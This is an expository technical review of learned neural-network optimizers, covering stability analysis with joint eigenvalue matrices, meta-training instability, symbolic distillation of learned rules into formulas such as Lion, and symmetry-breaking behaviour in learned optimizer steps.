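The simplest explanation is ordinary adaptation, in which larger gradients lead to lower learning rates. The other three optimizers adapt this way, and the MNIST optimizer may too. Biases have larger gradients on this task, so they would then get lower rates without any special treatment. This would also explain the differences between layers if later layers had smaller gradients. A more interesting possibility is that the optimizer distinguishes types of parameter by some other pattern in their gradients, such as how noisy they are or how quickly they shrink.

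A researcher could distinguish these explanations by taking recorded gradients of a typical bias, scaling them down to the size of a typical weight's, and feeding them to the optimizer. If the bias's learning rate rose to match the weight's, size alone would explain the difference. If it stayed low, the optimizer would be responding to something else in the gradient sequence.

Using recorded gradients also prevents the learning rate from affecting later gradients, as it would in a real run. In a real run, a layer that trains faster may reach small gradients sooner, and those small gradients may then raise its learning rate further. Averages from real runs therefore cannot show whether a difference between layers began with the gradients or the learning rates.

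One could test whether the differences help by moving every parameter's state to the same point on the line at regular intervals and checking whether the MNIST loss gets worse. More recent systems build in some such distinctions rather than leaving them all to the gradients. *Celo2* applies its learned rule to weight matrices and uses Adam for one-dimensional arrays, which include biases. In its tests on the language model GPT-2, this division worked better than using the learned rule everywhere. The result supports treating the two kinds of parameter differently, but it does not show whether biases need a lower rate.

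Statistics of each weight array do not always help a learned scheduler. Earlier hierarchical optimizers used them to help set step sizes, but *Celo* reports that a task-agnostic scheduler works better on unseen tasks. Similarly, learning-rate differences between layers that help on one MNIST network could hurt on a network whose layers have different gradients.

### How novel is the adaptation?

The title of the 2021 study refers to "known and novel mechanisms", and learning-rate adaptation is the study's main candidate for a novel one. The claim of novelty became weaker between versions. The 2020 workshop abstract lists "a new form of learning rate adaptation", the abstract on the 2021 conference page has "new forms", and the finished paper's abstract has only "learning rate adaptation".

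In the main text of the workshop version, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already limited the claim by describing the effect as similar to that of AdaGrad or RMSProp and calling the mechanism that produces it "novel". This narrower claim has good support on the first three tasks, because none of the hand-designed rules in the comparison lowers its learning rate by moving a signed memory into the flat part of a nonlinear function. The claim is weaker on MNIST, because AdaGrad already stores its learning rates along a line of fixed points.

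A new implementation matters to someone choosing an optimizer only if it leads to different steps. The learned rule differs from RMSProp in that its rates have upper and lower limits, it depends on the absolute size of the gradients, and it may respond differently when they alternate in sign. But a designer could reproduce the limits with familiar parts. The constant ε in Adam already caps the effective learning rate when gradients are tiny, and adding an ordinary momentum step would keep the total rate from falling too far when gradients are large.

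One could test whether these differences matter by measuring the learned rate at each gradient size, hand-designing a momentum rule whose rate follows the same curve, and tuning its remaining settings on the same problems. If this rule matched the learned optimizer on Rosenbrock, where there is no clear schedule to confound the comparison, the curve would be the useful discovery, and engineers could use it without the GRU. If the rule did no better than tuned RMSProp, the new mechanism would only be another way to get the same performance.

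## The optimizer coupled to the problem it is solving

Fixed-point analysis assumes a constant gradient, but in training each step moves the parameter, and its new position determines the next gradient. Because of this feedback, a run can diverge even if the optimizer's state would settle under any constant gradient. Whether the run diverges depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Jacobian J does not include. Predicting convergence therefore requires a linear model of the optimizer and the problem together.

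### One matrix for both

Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvature λ and x is the distance from its lowest point, so the gradient is λx. Let d = h − h* be the displacement of the optimizer state from its fixed point at zero gradient. Near that point,

d(k+1) = J·d(k) + λb·x(k)

The parameter changes by w·h(k+1). The readout at the fixed point, w·h*, has to be zero, or the parameter would drift away from the minimum. The change therefore equals w·d(k+1), and substituting the first equation gives

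x(k+1) = w·J·d(k) + (1 + λ·w·b)·x(k)

Each step multiplies the combined state (d, x) by a single matrix, written here row by row:

M = [[J, λb], [w·J, 1 + λ·w·b]]

For an optimizer with 256 units, M has 257 rows and columns. A run that starts close enough to the minimum converges if every eigenvalue μ of M has a magnitude below 1.

For momentum, J = β, b = 1 and w = −α, so the eigenvalues of M solve

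μ² − (1 + β − αλ)·μ + β = 0

If β is between 0 and 1, both magnitudes are below 1 when αλ is between 0 and 2(1 + β). Setting β to zero gives the usual upper limit of 2 for gradient descent. The table uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

| Curvature λ | Eigenvalues of M | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 and 0.901 | The error halves in about 690 steps |
| 1 | 0.9 ± 0.3i, magnitude 0.95 | The error halves in about 13 steps |
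| 40 | −0.6 and −1.5 | The error changes sign and grows by half at every step |

The optimizer's own eigenvalue is 0.9 in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell whether training converges. J describes what the network computes from a given sequence of gradients, and M determines whether training converges on a particular problem. The two are connected in the learned optimizer that recovered momentum. During meta-training, its top mode approached the settings given by Polyak's formulas, which minimize the largest eigenvalue magnitude of M over a range of curvatures.

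The same matrix M also applies to a bowl with many parameters if all their optimizer states rest at the same fixed point. The linearized rule is then the same for every parameter, so one can rotate the coordinates to the bowl's principal directions and use M separately in each, with that direction's λ. This fails for the MNIST optimizer because its states can settle at different points along a line, each with its own J and b. One can then no longer treat the directions separately, and the combined matrix for 82,250 parameters has about 21 million rows.

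### Steep directions and alternating gradients

Eliminating d from the eigenvalue problem leaves a condition on the weights K(i) that the linearized optimizer gives to gradients i steps old:

μ − 1 = λ·[K(0) + K(1)/μ + K(2)/μ² + …]

In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) derive the same condition for any optimizer that weights each gradient only by its age. Two learned optimizers with stable states and the same weights have the same curvature limit, even if their internal states look different.

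In a steep direction, instability often begins when μ reaches −1 and the parameter jumps to the opposite side of the minimum at every step. The gradients then alternate in sign, and the limit is

λ·|K(0) − K(1) + K(2) − …| = 2

For momentum, the alternating sum has size α/(1 + β). In a flat direction the gradient barely changes between steps, so progress depends on the plain sum, which has size α/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, the plain sum is 19 times the alternating sum, whereas for gradient descent the two are equal.

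Fast modes contribute little to a long memory but can dominate the alternating sum. Nesterov momentum's extra fast mode lowers the limit on αλ from 3.8 to about 1.36 when β = 0.9. The effect is larger in the hypothetical network described earlier, which has one slow mode and 255 weak fast ones. The slow mode alone would be stable up to a curvature of 39, but the whole network is stable only up to about 2.7. A researcher who kept only the slow mode because it is the most prominent would overestimate the largest stable curvature about 14-fold.

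Lee and Lee also show that some optimizers first become unstable at a complex μ rather than at μ = −1. A full stability check therefore requires tracking all the eigenvalues of M as λ increases.

### Instability with bounded steps

The one-unit optimizer with the tanh behaves like momentum near its fixed point, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. On a bowl with curvature 40, the linear model predicts exponential growth, but the tanh limits each step to 0.1. A run that starts near the minimum ends up alternating forever between about 0.025 and −0.025. GRU optimizers also have a maximum step size, so when they are unstable, the loss may stop falling rather than explode.

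*Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) defines an optimizer's stability region as the learning rates and curvatures for which its runs stay bounded. The one-unit optimizer is stable by that definition on a bowl of any curvature, but it settles at the minimum only if the curvature is below 38.

### How instability disrupts meta-training

An unstable optimizer is also hard to improve by meta-training. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, explain why with a model that leaves out the optimizer's memory. Their noisy quadratic model is a bowl whose minimum ξ moves to a new random position at every step, which imitates the noise from random batches:

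loss = ½(x − ξ)ᵀ·H·(x − ξ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. The update has a fixed part, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate α, and a learned part, a matrix P that meta-training adjusts:

x(k+1) = x(k) − (αI + P)·g(k)

Apart from the noise, each step multiplies x by

A = I − (αI + P)·H

A is the counterpart of M for an optimizer with no state. The stability theorem assumes that H is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, that α is not negative, and that P is diagonalizable with real eigenvalues. No eigenvalue of A then has a magnitude above 1 if

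- the smallest eigenvalue of P is at least −α, and
- the largest eigenvalue of P is at most 2/λmax(H) − α, where λmax(H) is the largest curvature.

An eigenvalue of A can have a magnitude of exactly 1, in which case the error need not shrink. The proof also requires that αI + P never turn a gradient into an uphill step. The lower bound ensures this only if P is symmetric, as preconditioning matrices usually are. For example, α = 0, H = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and P = [[1, −10], [0, 0.5]] meet all the stated conditions, yet A has eigenvalues of about 1.1 and 4.4.

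The two bounds describe a trade-off. Suppose there is one parameter with curvature 1 and the learned part has the wrong sign, P = −0.05. Each step multiplies the error by 1.05, and adding a fixed part with α = 0.1 changes this multiplier to 0.95, so the error shrinks. But if the curvature is 15 and P = 0.1, the same addition changes the multiplier from −0.5 to −2, so the error grows in magnitude.

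Meta-training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to P, and the loss at step t depends on A raised to the power 2t. With one parameter and a multiplier a, the derivative of a^(2t) is 2t·a^(2t−1). At step 200, this is about 0.0000005 for a = 0.95 and 110 billion for a = 1.05. A slightly unstable optimizer produces very large meta-gradients with very high variance, so they are a poor guide to fixing the instability.

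Harrison and colleagues tested this on a bowl-shaped loss with two parameters. Values of α within the stable range reduced the variance of the meta-gradients, especially in long runs. With a well-chosen α, meta-training came close to the best possible result in under 1,000 iterations. With a poor choice, it could take 100 times as long or fail.

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation but do not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues used them and still found large, noisy meta-gradients when they trained on the late parts of runs too early in meta-training. To address this, they blended the learned optimizer's steps with those of Adam or Muon and gradually reduced the hand-designed optimizer's share to zero, while also training the learned optimizer to imitate the hand-designed one. The hand-designed share acts somewhat like the fixed part in Harrison and colleagues' model, but the finished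 optimizer does not include it.

### Three ways to move the eigenvalues

Harrison and colleagues use the model to motivate three design changes.

| Change | Effect on the eigenvalues of A | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed descent term | Lowers them, which can correct directions where the learned part moves uphill | Can push some below −1 |
| Penalize large weights in the learned part | Shrinks P, which moves them towards 1 | At exactly 1, the parameter makes no progress |
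| Precondition the update by dividing it by the square root of the curvature | Makes them depend less on the problem | Loosens the upper bound only if the largest curvature is above 1 |

The changes work best together. The weight penalty limits how much harm the learned part can do, and the fixed term keeps the parameter moving downhill. Preconditioning changes the upper bound on P to 2/√λmax(H) − α. When the largest curvature is 100, this raises the limit on α + P from 0.02 to 0.2.

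The learned part may also have to cancel a descent term of constant size. If α = 1 and the best total learning rate is 0.1, the learned part has to supply −0.9. If its output is 10% too small, at −0.81, the total is 0.19, almost double the intended rate. Harrison and colleagues therefore let the network adjust the size of the descent term directly.

The STAR optimizer applies these changes to a small network that updates each parameter separately, and uses a combination of Adam and aggregated momentum as the descent term. After meta-training on runs of 2,000 steps, it stayed stable for almost 100 times as many steps, while the unmodified network diverged.

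Experiments that removed one change at a time only partly support the analysis. Without the descent term, meta-training was slower and reached worse solutions, as the model predicts. Preconditioning improved results on the training tasks but had mixed effects on new tasks, where reducing dependence on the problem should have helped most.

The theorem also doesn't cover memory. STAR's memory consists of running averages that are stable by design, but that does not guarantee convergence, since momentum's velocity is stable in the same sense and momentum still diverges at a curvature of 40. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent optimizers require a joint analysis of state and parameters, which they call challenging and leave to future work. Near a minimum, M provides the linear part of that analysis. Maheswaranathan and colleagues released their trained weights, so anyone could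 compute M for the linear-regression optimizer and compare the curvature limit it implies with the highest curvatures in that task.

### From bowls to neural networks

Unlike the curvature of a bowl, the curvature of a neural network's loss changes during training. Under gradient descent, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/α and then stays near it, a phenomenon called the edge of stability. Crossing this limit need not make training diverge, because the network can move to a region with lower curvature.

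In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee measured how well the bowl formula predicts this edge. They trained a small network on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with 13 optimizers, using exact gradients, and divided the observed curvature by the predicted limit. For adaptive methods, they first rescaled the curvature by the optimizer's step sizes. The typical ratio was 0.95 for momentum and 0.96 for Adam. For gradient descent it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased, and for AdaGrad it reached 21. They attribute the mismatch to the formula's assumption that updates follow the steepest direction, since real updates often don't. The MNIST optimizer stores learning rates much as AdaGrad does, so the bowl formula may be unreliable for it too.

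Much less of the optimizer's structure matters below the edge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten optimizers over a wide range of learning rates. When each learning rate was multiplied by the sum of the optimizer's weights on past gradients, the curves for loss and curvature almost coincided until the runs approached the edge. The bowl equation gives the same result for flat directions. A learned optimizer's detailed eigenvalues may therefore matter mainly near the edge. However, the experiment excluded adaptive methods, and the theory assumes weights that depend only on age.

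*Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalues filtering at equilibrium* (2025) proves that, for almost every starting point and step size, the optimizers it studies cannot converge to a point whose curvature violates the stability bound. This holds even when the loss is not bowl-shaped. The theorem does not guarantee that a run converges.

Large models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so a matrix computed at the minimum may never apply to them. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) treats a language model's weights and Adam's memory as one evolving state and follows small perturbations of it through training. Researchers could do the same with a learned optimizer's state in place of Adam's memory, without needing a fixed point.

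### Building convergence into the rule

Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, ensure convergence by adding a learned term to an algorithm that already converges:

x(k+1) = baseline step from x(k) + v(k)

A neural network chooses the term v(k), whose size must stay below a polynomial in k times γ^k, where γ is the factor by which the baseline reduces the distance to the solution at each step. For gradient descent on a class of smooth functions that includes some non-convex ones, provably no such term can prevent convergence, however badly the network was trained. The same form can also represent every algorithm that converges at this rate and whose steps shrink equally fast.

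The guarantee concerns the end of a run and barely restricts the beginning. With a condition number of 100, the γ given for gradient descent is 0.99995, so γ^k falls by only 1% in 200 steps. In a run of the length used in the 2021 study, the learned term could still make the loss much worse. Neural-network training also generally falls outside the problem classes the proofs cover.

*Celo2* takes a more practical approach, with no such guarantee. Because it normalizes the step for each array of weights, the step does not shrink as the gradient approaches zero. With a constant step size, the parameters cannot settle at a minimum, and M does not exist at that point because the update changes abruptly when the gradient changes sign. Convergence depends on the user's schedule reducing the step size. On a language model with 30 million parameters, normalization lowered the validation loss from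 3.96 to 3.81, but the highest learning rate tried, 0.001, gave worse results than 0.00046.

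## Replacing a learned optimizer with an equation

If a learned optimizer's mechanisms amount to a short rule, the network could be replaced with an equation that people could read and check. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested that the mechanisms they found might be compressed into such an equation. On linear regression, they replaced one GRU with a momentum rule derived from its Jacobian. Symbolic distillation fits a short equation directly to the network's inputs and outputs, without analyzing its state.

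In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to replace several learned optimizers with equations. They wanted a rule that was readable and needed less memory, because a recurrent optimizer must store a state for every parameter it trains.

### From recorded steps to a formula

The procedure has five stages:

1. Train a learned optimizer in the usual way.
2. Run it on sample problems and record its inputs and the steps it takes. Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 samples.
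3. Choose the variables and operators that an equation may contain. The variables are normally the last 20 values of each input, such as the last 20 gradients. The operators include arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials and functions such as tanh, sinh and asinh (the inverse of sinh).
4. Start a genetic search with 200 candidate equations. Change them at random, for example by swapping an operator or deleting a term, and keep those that fit the recorded steps well for their length.
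5. Pick one of the surviving equations, which range from short and rough to long and close-fitting.

One of their examples comes from the LSTM optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues, meta-trained on small image classifiers:

Δx(t) = 0.013·e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(g(t)) + S(t)) − 1]

S(t) = c₀·tanh(g(t)) + c₁·tanh(g(t−1)) + … + c₁₉·tanh(g(t−19))

The first factor depends only on the step number t. It falls from 0.013 at the start to about 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100, so it acts as a decaying learning-rate schedule. The sum S(t) combines past gradients with fixed weights, as momentum does, and the tanh limits how much each gradient contributes. The function erfc(u) − 1 falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as u increases, so the size of the whole step levels off for large gradients, as it does with gradient clipping.

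These three mechanisms are also on the 2021 list, but here they were found in a different kind of network by a different method. The schedule is the least certain of the three, because it is hard to tell from a fit to recorded runs whether the network has an internal clock or is responding to shrinking gradients. The zero-gradient test separates these two explanations more easily. The formula's schedule also decays forever, unlike a learned clock.

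### Two measures of a learned rule

Zheng and colleagues used the equations to define two numbers for comparing optimizers. The temporal perception field is the average age of the gradients that a rule uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

TPF = (0·|c₀| + 1·|c₁| + … + 19·|c₁₉|) / (|c₀| + |c₁| + … + |c₁₉|)

For momentum with an unlimited window, this measure equals β/(1 − β), which is 9 steps for β = 0.9 and 99 steps for β = 0.99. With a window of only 20 gradients, it would be about 9 steps for β = 0.99, so it misses the slow modes that matter most in the fixed-point analysis. The values for two LSTMs, 25.2 and 27.4, are higher than a 20-gradient window allows, so they must come from a longer window or a different formula.

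Mapping complexity is the complexity score of the simplest equation that matches the network to within a chosen error. The score rises with the number and variety of operators and the number of variables in the equation. It also depends heavily on which variables are available. An approximate formula from Zheng and colleagues gives momentum a score of about 400 at β = 0.9, nearly twice that of their most complex network. Momentum scores this high, despite being a two-line rule, because an equation with no state has to include every past gradient separately. Adam scores 1 if its own normalized average is among the available variables.

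Zheng and colleagues trained networks on a small MNIST classifier, distilled them into equations, and tested both the networks and the equations on a deeper classifier to see how much performance the equations lost. The table does not include the original LSTM.

| Network | Inputs | Mapping complexity | Loss with the network | Loss with the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, improved training | Raw gradients | 220.6 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
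| *RNNprop*, improved training | Two Adam-style features | 121.4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| *RNNprop* | Two Adam-style features | 104.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Smaller *RNNprop* | Two Adam-style features | 80.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Smaller *RNNprop*, extra feature | Three Adam-style features | 67.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The equation for the most complex network, the LSTM, did much worse than the network itself, with a loss of 0.33 ± 0.19 compared with 0.19 ± 0.16. The equation for the simplest network did almost as well as the network it replaced. However, even the LSTM's gap, the largest, is smaller than the spread in its losses.

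The measure did lead to one useful prediction. *RNNprop* had a fairly simple equation, which suggested that the network was larger than necessary. When Zheng and colleagues cut it from two layers to one and reduced its input layer, the loss fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

### A good fit with the wrong operations

Before trusting the method's equation for an unknown rule, one can check whether the method recovers a known rule. Zheng and colleagues ran this check with gradients from training an image classifier. They report the fit as R², the share of variation in the target that the equation accounts for.

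| Known rule | R² | Recovered equation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.0 | The same formula |
| Momentum, β = 0.6 | 0.97 | Nearly correct weights on the five newest gradients, then an asinh term |
| Adam | 0.89 | A ratio of roughly the right form, with extra asinh terms |

The most revealing check used a made-up formula with a square, two linear terms and an exponential:

g(t)² + g(t−1) + 2g(t−2) + e^g(t−4)

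The search returned

0.997·g(t)² + 2·tanh(0.47·g(t−1) + g(t−2) − 0.101·g(t−9)) + 1.0007 + g(t−4)

The exponential has disappeared and a tanh has replaced the linear terms, yet R² is 0.98 because e^u is close to 1 + u and tanh(u) is close to u when u is small. The two formulas give 1.42 and 1.38 if every gradient is 0.1, but 38 and 15 if every gradient is 3.

The regression faithfully reproduces momentum's weights, which supports reading the sum in the LSTM equation as a kind of momentum. It does not faithfully reproduce the functions applied to the gradients, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that it does so for the known equations. Someone who interpreted the recovered formula the way the LSTM's formula is interpreted would report clipping in a rule that has no clipping and grows exponentially in one of its variables.

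The same problem affects the trained networks. Zheng and colleagues distilled an LSTM twice, with and without the hyperbolic functions tanh, sinh and asinh, and got R² values of 0.54 and 0.53. They suggest that the functions may keep appearing because random mutation favors them when gradients are noisy, or because the LSTM itself contains tanh functions. Plotting the network's update function at large gradients would show whether the rule saturates, which the fits cannot do.

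A poor fit is also hard to interpret. On two simple problems, the search reached only 0.83 and 0.85 for momentum with β = 0.5, although almost all of that rule's memory fits within 20 gradients. For Adam it reached 0.25 and 0.31. Its scores of 0.46 and 0.54 for the LSTM could therefore reflect either a complicated rule or a weak search. The LSTM equations changed completely with the problem used for meta-training. One resembled Adam, while another compared the signs of the two newest gradients. The networks may have learned different rules, or, since the equations left about half of the variation unexplained, the search may have found different rough approximations to similar rules.

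### Familiar parts supplied as inputs

The main equation in the study comes from the smaller *RNNprop* with the extra feature:

Δx(t) = −Σ W·γ·tanh(z/γ)

The sum runs over three features and their recent values. Here z is the value of a feature, W is its weight, and γ sets the size at which the tanh starts to level off. The first feature is Adam's step, m/√v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. The second is the gradient divided by √v, as in RMSProp, and the third is a variant of the first with adjustable exponents.

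The equation fit the network's steps with an R² of 0.88, which leaves a typical error of about a third of the steps' standard deviation. It contains Adam's parts because Zheng and colleagues supplied them to the network and then to the search, so their presence doesn't show whether meta-training would discover adaptive scaling by itself. The 2021 networks received only raw gradients, so their adaptation is much better evidence of learning.

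Zheng and colleagues trained the equation's constants further on ResNet-50, an image model with 23.5 million parameters. The tuned equation reached 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.3% for the best tuned version of gradient descent with momentum. In one test, the equation reached 91.3% before this extra training and 95.4% after it. These results show that the form of the equation makes a good optimizer, but not that the tuned equation describes the original network, because the extra training changed the constants.

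Longer equations were not more reliable. An equation with a complexity of 100 reached 95.4% accuracy, but one with a complexity of 200 reached only 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

A later study, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested distillation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and found that it works poorly with many inputs. It worked well for a learned penalty function with seven inputs. For OPEN, a learned optimizer that also receives information such as a parameter's depth in the network, the search produced formulas that were almost constant. One of them gave undefined numbers in new environments.

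That was the version of OPEN with no recurrent state. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt the recurrent version, because including 20 past values of each input would have given the search more than 380 variables. They rated the interpretability of distilled equations as medium, since the equations tend to contain many unexplained constants.

They had more success asking a language model to write optimizers as code. The model, o3-mini, had trouble with OPEN's many inputs, but it dates from early 2025, and current models may not have this problem. This approach produces a new optimizer rather than explaining the trained one. In the recurrent case, the best proposal was very similar to Adam.

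### Lion, a rule discovered as a formula

One can also skip the neural-network optimizer and search for a formula directly. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote optimizers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They began with AdamW, inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time, trained a small model with each new program, and kept the better ones. The full search took the equivalent of one TPU chip running for about 3,000 days. Starting from a good rule was important. In a separate test of more than 2 million random programs, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

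Many programs kept improving on the small models while getting worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on successively larger tasks before choosing one. The chosen program first clipped the gradient and applied an arcsine to it, and later computed a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. Removing the clipping and the arcsine did not reduce quality, so a list of the program's parts would have included steps that contributed nothing noticeable.

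The simplified rule is Lion:

u(k) = 0.9·m(k) + 0.1·g(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) − α·[sign(u(k)) + λ·x(k)]

m(k+1) = 0.99·m(k) + 0.01·g(k)

Here m is a running average of the gradient. The term λ·x is weight decay, which pulls each parameter towards zero. Apart from this pull, every parameter moves by exactly α at each step.

The simplification also shortened the rule's memory. The original program updated its average in two stages, with constants 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues round the product of these constants to 0.99, but it is about 0.997, which gives a memory about three times as long as 0.99 does.

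In u, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the one before it 0.009, and the weights then fall by 1% for each step further back. Like Nesterov momentum, this combines a slow velocity with an extra response to the newest gradient. The combination improved accuracy on ImageNet, where a small image model reached 79.5% with Lion, about 78.2% with a single constant of either 0.9 or 0.99, and 78.9% with AdamW.

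### What problem does Lion solve?

Although every part of Lion had a precedent and the whole rule fits on three lines, it was unclear why it worked or whether it would converge. Chen and colleagues suggested that taking the sign adds noise that helps a model perform well on new data. As evidence, they cited an image model that had higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was 2 percentage points more accurate on validation data.

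A fuller explanation came eight months later. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, proved that Lion minimizes the loss subject to a limit on every parameter:

minimize f(x), with |x| ≤ 1/λ for each parameter

The limit follows from the update rule. If a parameter is larger than 1/λ, the decay term λ·x is greater than 1. The sign term can push outwards by at most 1, so the parameter moves back whatever the gradient is. Even under the strongest outward push, each step multiplies the excess over 1/λ by (1 − αλ). At exactly 1/λ, the two terms can cancel, and the parameter then stays there.

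This differs from how people usually think of weight decay. For example, suppose λ = 0.5, which makes the limit 2, and the loss is ½(x − a)², which has its minimum at a. If a = 1, Lion approaches 1, as it would without decay, provided the learning rate shrinks. If a = 10, it stops at 2. Adding the ordinary penalty ½λx² to the loss would instead move the two solutions to about 0.67 and 6.7.

Proving that Lion makes progress inside the limits was harder, because the loss can rise temporarily. Chen, Liu and colleagues worked backwards from known inequalities, "with some guesswork", to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system evolves. This function is the loss plus a term that measures the mismatch between the parameters and the running average. The proof treats the steps as continuous motion, and a separate analysis covers discrete steps. In an experiment with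 λ = 10, all the weights of an image model moved inside the predicted range of ±0.1 within about 200 steps.

The theory has since led to more results. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a solution of the constrained problem at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. Sfyraki and Wang showed in 2025 that Lion is a special case of the stochastic Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method for constrained problems, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025). *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the same kind of proof to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer for which the constraint limits how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

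The constraint comes from the interaction between the sign function and the weight decay, so listing Lion's parts would not have revealed it. Having the formula still made the explanation much easier to find, because the argument for the limit takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Newer formula searches

Smaller searches have since found rules that beat standard optimizers on small tasks. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved combinations of seven familiar terms on three image datasets and obtained

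Δx = −α·[0.73·sign(g) + 3.63·m/(√v + ε)]

On a measure that is mostly test accuracy, the evolved rule scored 0.697 on CIFAR-10 and Adam scored 0.647. But with α = 0.0012, the rule's Adam-like term has a learning rate of about 0.0044, more than four times Adam's usual 0.001, and the rule also has a warm-up and a decay. Marfinetz describes no tuning of Adam's learning rate or schedule, so the advantage may not come from the new sign term.

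The evolved rule omits Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. Marfinetz suggests that the warm-up makes the correction redundant. The new averaging constants, 0.855 and 0.936, provide another explanation. Without the correction, the Adam-like part of the first step is about 0.57 times its corrected length with these constants, compared with 3.2 times under Adam's usual settings. Omitting the correction therefore does little harm even without a warm-up.

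Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, trained three tiny networks to approximate ten mathematical formulas, which gave 30 test cases. In 25 of them, the search found a weight-update rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. Error fell by 44% overall in those cases. Four of the five failures involved the largest network. Each training run lasted only ten epochs (passes through the data).

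The winning rules had no common form. In 14 cases the search stopped because it had found 100 rules better than the best standard one. Finkelstein and Brum conclude that many algebraically different rules perform about equally well. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence of which rule a trained network uses.

Some of the winning formulas are also not optimizers in the usual sense. The search looked for a formula for the new weight rather than for a change to the old one, and none of the four forms that recurred across test cases includes the old weight. The simplest sets each weight to a constant times the average gradient, plus another constant. This can reduce the error within ten epochs, but once the gradients vanished, every weight in the network would have the same value.

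## Behaviour beyond the familiar mechanisms

Researchers have also reported behaviour in learned optimizers that momentum, clipping, schedules and learning-rate adaptation do not obviously explain. The 2021 study reported one case, the update function that bends back on MNIST. Most of the others come from optimizers that receive gradients from more than one parameter, or from studies of whole training runs.

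### A pull towards zero

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks and then ran it on a loss with two parameters:

f(x, y) = ½(x − y)²

Every point on the diagonal x = y is a minimum. Adam went to the nearest point on the diagonal and stopped. The learned optimizer also approached the diagonal but drifted towards the origin, where the loss is no lower than elsewhere on the line.

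No rule that receives only gradients could reach the origin from every starting point. The gradient is (x − y, y − x), which stays the same if both parameters increase by the same amount. Runs that start at (3, 1) and (−1, −3) therefore receive identical gradients, take identical steps and stay 4 apart in each coordinate, so they cannot both end at the origin. The 2020 optimizer can take different steps in the two runs because it also receives the parameters' values.

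Weight decay produces the same kind of path. Suppose gradient descent has a learning rate of 0.1 and also multiplies each parameter by 0.999 at every step. From (2, 0) it reaches about (0.99, 0.97) after 20 steps, then moves down the diagonal and passes (0.5, 0.5) around step 690. Meta-training could have favoured this because it minimized the loss on validation data not used in the inner training, and weight decay often lowers that loss. The pull is therefore probably weight decay, a familiar technique, although not one of the four that the 2021 study found. The 2021 networks could not have learned it, since they never received a parameter's value.

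The training tasks included quadratic bowls and simple two-dimensional functions. If many of these had minima near the origin, the optimizer may have learned to pull parameters toward it because solutions usually lay there. The pull may also not be proportional to the parameter, because the optimizer normalizes its inputs, in some cases by the size of a whole array of parameters. Ordinary weight decay takes a step ten times as long at (1, 1) as at (0.1, 0.1), so running the optimizer from both points would test whether its pull scales the same way.

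The preference was visible only because the test loss had many equally good minima. Metz and colleagues warn that there are no good methods for identifying the biases a learned optimizer has acquired. They also cite other researchers' suggestion that learned optimizers could make advanced AI systems behave in ways their designers did not intend, though they see no immediate danger from their own optimizers.

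### Steps that break a network's symmetries

Some changes to a network's weights do not change its output. A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which turns one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score does not affect the probabilities. Raising all the output biases by the same amount therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so their gradients must add up to zero. The gradients of the weights that connect any one input of the final layer to all the classes must also add up to zero.

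Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, used three such symmetries to compare learned and hand-designed optimizers.

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change that leaves the loss the same | Constraint on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Softmax output | Add one number to all output biases | The biases' gradients sum to zero |
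| Rescaling | Neuron with a ReLU or Leaky ReLU activation | Multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | Weight times gradient has the same total on the incoming side (with the bias) as on the outgoing side |
| Scaling | Neuron with batch normalization, which standardizes its input over each batch | Multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number | Weight times gradient sums to zero |

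Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata meta-trained LSTM optimizers like those of Andrychowicz and colleagues on MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, in runs of up to 200 steps. They measured how far each step departed from the constraints. The learned optimizers' steps mostly departed further than those of momentum or Adam. The learned optimizers' departure grew fastest at the start, when the loss was also falling fastest. Lion's departure grew more gradually and ended higher.

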